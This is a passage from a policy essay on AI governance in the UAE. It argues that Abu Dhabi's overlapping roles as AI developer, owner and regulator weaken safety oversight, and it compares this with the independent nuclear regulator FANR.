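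G42's break with China is an imperfect test, though, because the company benefited from obeying. It was giving up old equipment to get better American chips. CSIS also found it odd that China had not complained in public, and suggested that the two countries might have reached a quiet understanding. Stopping a profitable model for safety reasons would bring no such reward, and Abu Dhabi's leaders are not known to have done it. They could just as easily order a release over their own engineers' objections.

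### Who gains by finding a fault?

A hypothetical example shows when it helps for the same person to own an AI developer and govern the country. Delaying a model by three months would cost its developer $30 million. Tests suggest a 2 per cent chance that criminals will use the model to cause $5 billion of damage. The expected damage is therefore $100 million, so the delay is worth its cost.

A private company that expects courts to make it pay for a tenth of the damage would weigh a $30 million gain against $10 million in liability and release the model. A ruler who owns the developer would also care about damage to his own country. If half the damage fell in the UAE, he would weigh the same gain against $50 million in damage and wait. But criminals can use an open-weight model anywhere. If nine-tenths of the damage fell abroad, the UAE's share would be only $10 million, and he would release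 the model too.

The ruler also has to hear about the 2 per cent. An engineer would have to tell a manager whose career depends on the launch, and the manager would have to tell a chairman who may already have announced it. In the United States, a rival company, a plaintiff's lawyer, an investor betting against the shares or a journalist could all benefit from finding the fault. Abu Dhabi has few such people. Its main developers all have links to the state, G42 is not listed, and a local journalist risks prosecution.

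Foreigners have therefore made some of the most important public corrections, as with K2 Think's test results and ToTok.

When the government set up its nuclear regulator, Abdulkhaleq Abdulla, a political scientist at UAE University, said that many laws tried to prevent conflicts of interest, but "by the day we see it at all levels of ...". He is quoted in the Belfer Center's *Independent regulator to monitor UAE nuclear power*, a newspaper article by Chris Stanton. The remark is more than a decade old, but the overlapping posts in Abu Dhabi's AI sector suggest that it still applies.

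### American developers also police themselves

Defenders of Abu Dhabi can fairly ask why critics single it out. American developers write their own safety frameworks, mostly run their own tests, choose their own auditors and lobby against rules they dislike. G42's framework scored better than those of Google DeepMind and Meta. The US president's family does business with G42's chairman.

All of this weakens the argument that Abu Dhabi should simply copy Washington. But the head of an American AI company cannot appoint the judges who hear a case against it, and does not run the security services or chair the council that makes AI policy. No developer could veto SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks. When self-policing fails in the United States, someone other than the company's leaders may step in, although often too late, while in Abu Dhabi that person would usually have to be the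 chairman or his brother.

### Surveillance

AI systems can transcribe, translate and search a million recorded phone calls a day and flag every caller who criticises a minister. A government would once have needed thousands of people to listen to that many calls. The UAE's history with DarkMatter makes such surveillance a realistic worry. Ray and colleagues, who are generally favourable to the UAE, cite a 2026 index from the Center for AI and Digital Policy that places the country in "Tier 4" and describes its independent oversight as weak.

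This danger can arise when a system works exactly as its owners intended, so the overlap between developer and government matters even more here than with a faulty model. An engineer at G42 who objected to a surveillance contract would be objecting to a company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser.

G42's deal with Microsoft provides one outside safeguard. According to CSIS, the deal reportedly forbids G42 to use Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance, and requires Microsoft's permission before G42 shares the technology with other governments or armed forces. These restrictions are valuable if Microsoft enforces them, but they would not cover a ministry that bought its own chips. Democracies also use AI for policing and spying, but their citizens have a better chance of challenging it in court or voting out the people responsible.

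### How the UAE organised nuclear power

The UAE published a nuclear policy in April 2008. It set up its regulator, the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR), under a federal law of September 2009. That December, Sheikh Khalifa, acting as ruler of Abu Dhabi, founded the Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation (ENEC) to build and own the reactors. ENEC hired a group led by the Korea Electric Power Corporation to build four reactors at Barakah, in Abu Dhabi. Al Bayan reports that they now supply about a quarter of the country's electricity.

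ENEC builds nuclear plants, and its *President Establishes Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation* also describes it as the Abu Dhabi government's investment arm for the nuclear sector. In nuclear power, the UAE therefore combined building and investing, two of the three roles that overlap in AI, but gave regulation to another body.

UAE Government's *Federal Decretal Law No. (6) of 2009* (2009) sets out FANR's powers and duties:

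- Only FANR can license nuclear activities. A company needs its approval at each stage, from choosing a site to running the reactor and closing it down.
- Its inspectors may enter a site at any time.
- It must publish its licences, its reasons for granting or refusing them, and any penalties. It may withhold trade secrets and sensitive security information.
- Its board members may not take part in the activities it regulates, even indirectly.
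- The law applies everywhere in the country, including the free zones.

ENEC applied for permission to build in December 2010, and FANR was still examining the application a year later. Construction began in 2012. The first reactor was due to supply electricity in 2017 but did not start operating until 2020. World Nuclear News' *IAEA completes UAE nuclear infrastructure review* reports that foreign reviewers still had ten recommendations in 2018, some of them about the operator's preparations. The government accepted a delay of about three years on one of its most prestigious projects, which suggests that FANR was not under orders to approve the reactor by a fixed date, although none of this proves that FANR caused the delay.

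### Inspections and peer reviews

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear organisation, inspects the UAE's nuclear programme under treaties the country has joined, to verify that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. Rasheed (2026) reports in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* that for the fourth year running the agency found all declared material in peaceful use and no sign of undeclared activities. This is the agency's highest level of assurance, but it does not cover reactor safety.

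The UAE invites teams of foreign regulators to review its nuclear safety. The most useful public example is the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the United Arab Emirates* (2011), for which thirteen experts from twelve countries spent ten days examining FANR, the UAE's nuclear regulator. They judged its "effective independence" high and satisfactory. They also found no way for anyone to appeal FANR's decisions to a court or another outside body, and suggested creating one. A later IAEA review found that the government still had to complete the system of fines. The Cabinet published a list of penalties in 2025, though this may have replaced an earlier list.

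Carl-Magnus Larsson, who led the 2011 team, said it was "impressed by the speed" with which the UAE had created its regulator, according to the IAEA. His comment suggests that a country can make decisions quickly and still have a separate regulator.

In May 2026 a drone strike started a fire in a generator near the Barakah nuclear plant, and one reactor lost its outside power supply. Six experts spent eight days in the UAE that October reviewing the response. They judged it effective but recommended closer coordination between the people responsible for safety and those responsible for security, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA says Barakah drone-strike response was effective* (2026). Years earlier, an advisory board under Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, had warned that the two groups needed clearer responsibilities, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *International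 Advisory Board (IAB) releases 2nd report*. Because both findings are public, outsiders can see that a similar problem has come up twice.

### What foreign suppliers demanded

The UAE needed foreign reactors, fuel and engineers, and the sellers wanted to be sure it would not build a nuclear bomb. US law requires a "123 agreement", named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act, before American companies can export reactors or fuel to a country. The UAE needed one even though it bought from Korea, because the Korean design used American technology. The US and the UAE signed an agreement in January 2009 and a revised version in May. The revised version took effect in December and is still in force.

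In the agreement, the UAE promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel, the two main routes to material for a bomb. It had already offered this in its 2008 policy, but the agreement made the promise binding and let the United States end its cooperation if the UAE broke it. The United States also would export only if the UAE accepted wider IAEA inspections. These parts of the programme depended most directly on a supplier's demands.

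The influence of any single supplier explains less about why the UAE made its nuclear regulator separate. The American agreement mainly concerns weapons rather than reactor safety. The UAE had also promised to meet the aims of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty that requires countries to separate their regulators from the organisations that promote nuclear power. It sent a draft of the 2009 law to the IAEA, France, Korea, Russia and the United States, and took their comments into account. Justin Dargin, an expert on Gulf energy politics, said at the time that the law's requirements were strict largely for international reasons, because the UAE wanted to show the world how it differed from Iran.

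Other countries had learned from their own mistakes the value of separating regulation from promotion. Until 1975 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress split it up partly because the two jobs conflicted. Bill Borchardt, a senior official at the US regulator, told a conference in Dubai that history had shown the benefit of an organisation "solely focused on safety".

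The UAE's new federal AI and Data Authority would fail that standard. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Unifies AI, Data and Cybersecurity Under New Cabinet-Level Authority* describes its "dual mandate" to speed up the use of AI and to govern it. Its chairman, Al Olama, said in 2025 that the country's AI ethos was acceleration, according to Economy Middle East's *Dubai AI Week*. Morgan Lewis sees no problem, arguing that regulation and commercial growth "are not competing objectives". That is often true, but a regulator matters most when the two conflict.

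### How independent is FANR?

The federal Cabinet appoints FANR's board for renewable three-year terms. The law lets the Cabinet replace a member for any action that conflicts with FANR's "interests or objectives", and a Cabinet that wanted to remove a stubborn member could probably find such an action. Stanton reported in 2009 that the law would protect board members from dismissal over an unpopular decision, but this wording gives them less protection than that. The Cabinet answers to the president, who is also the ruler of Abu Dhabi, whose government set up ENEC.

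Hamad Al Kaabi also promoted the UAE's nuclear programme abroad while helping to lead FANR, the body that regulated it at home. He became the UAE's ambassador to the IAEA in 2008 and FANR's deputy chairman in 2009. UAE Mission to the IAEA's *FANR Board of Management Holds Third Session of the Year* (2016) shows him still holding both posts. The 2011 reviewers based their favourable view of FANR's independence partly on a conversation with a board member, probably Al Kaabi, who met them to discuss it.

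Gulf News' *Long-time FANR architect takes helm of UAE nuclear regulatory body* reports that the president appointed Al Kaabi as FANR's director general by federal decree in June 2026. The 2009 law gives that decision to the board, though a later amendment may have changed the rule. A director who owes the job to the president will find it harder to refuse him.

So FANR only partly passes the test of independence. It does well on access and power, and fairly well on publication. If the president insisted on starting an unsafe reactor, FANR probably could not stop him for long. But most safety problems, such as a badly trained operator or a faulty valve, never reach a president, and FANR's inspectors can deal with them without ENEC's permission. The inspectors' careers also depend on finding such problems.

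### What could carry over to AI

| Feature of the nuclear programme | Where it came from | Could the UAE copy it for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| A separate regulator with the sole power to license | UAE law, with foreign advice | Yes, for the few most powerful models |
| No board member with a role in the industry | UAE law | Yes, but AIATC's chairman and three other members could not serve |
| A duty to publish decisions | UAE law | Yes, except for dangerous technical details |
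| Peer reviews by foreign regulators | The UAE's own invitations | Yes, with experts from foreign AI safety institutes |
| Regular international inspections | Treaties and US demands | Not yet, because no AI treaty provides for them |
| A ban on the most dangerous activities | A UAE offer that the US agreement made binding | Only partly, because a general model can develop a dangerous ability that nobody planned |

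The UAE could adopt the first four on its own. FANR is a federal body that regulates a company founded by Abu Dhabi's ruler, so the federal structure doesn't prevent the UAE from having a similar regulator for TII and G42.

Foreign pressure would be harder to reproduce with AI. A reactor needs new fuel every year or two, so a supplier can enforce its conditions for decades, whereas AI chips keep working after the sale. The New Lines Institute, an American think tank, argues that continued chip exports give Washington leverage to seek closer cooperation on regulation. But Leber and colleagues expect the relaxed export rules of July 2026 to increase the UAE's influence over American AI policy, which would reverse the 2009 relationship. Washington also asked for less this time, since its published rules do not call for an independent AI regulator.

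AI is also harder to inspect, because a model, unlike a reactor, can be hidden or copied onto a hard drive. Developers can train several models in a year, whereas ENEC took most of a decade to build the first of its four reactors. A regulator that spent eighteen months on each AI licence would be too slow to be useful. It would instead have to approve a developer's testing methods in advance and examine only the most capable models individually.

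Creating the regulator need not take long. The UAE passed the law founding its nuclear regulator, FANR, seventeen months after publishing a nuclear policy paper and more than ten years before its first reactor started operating.
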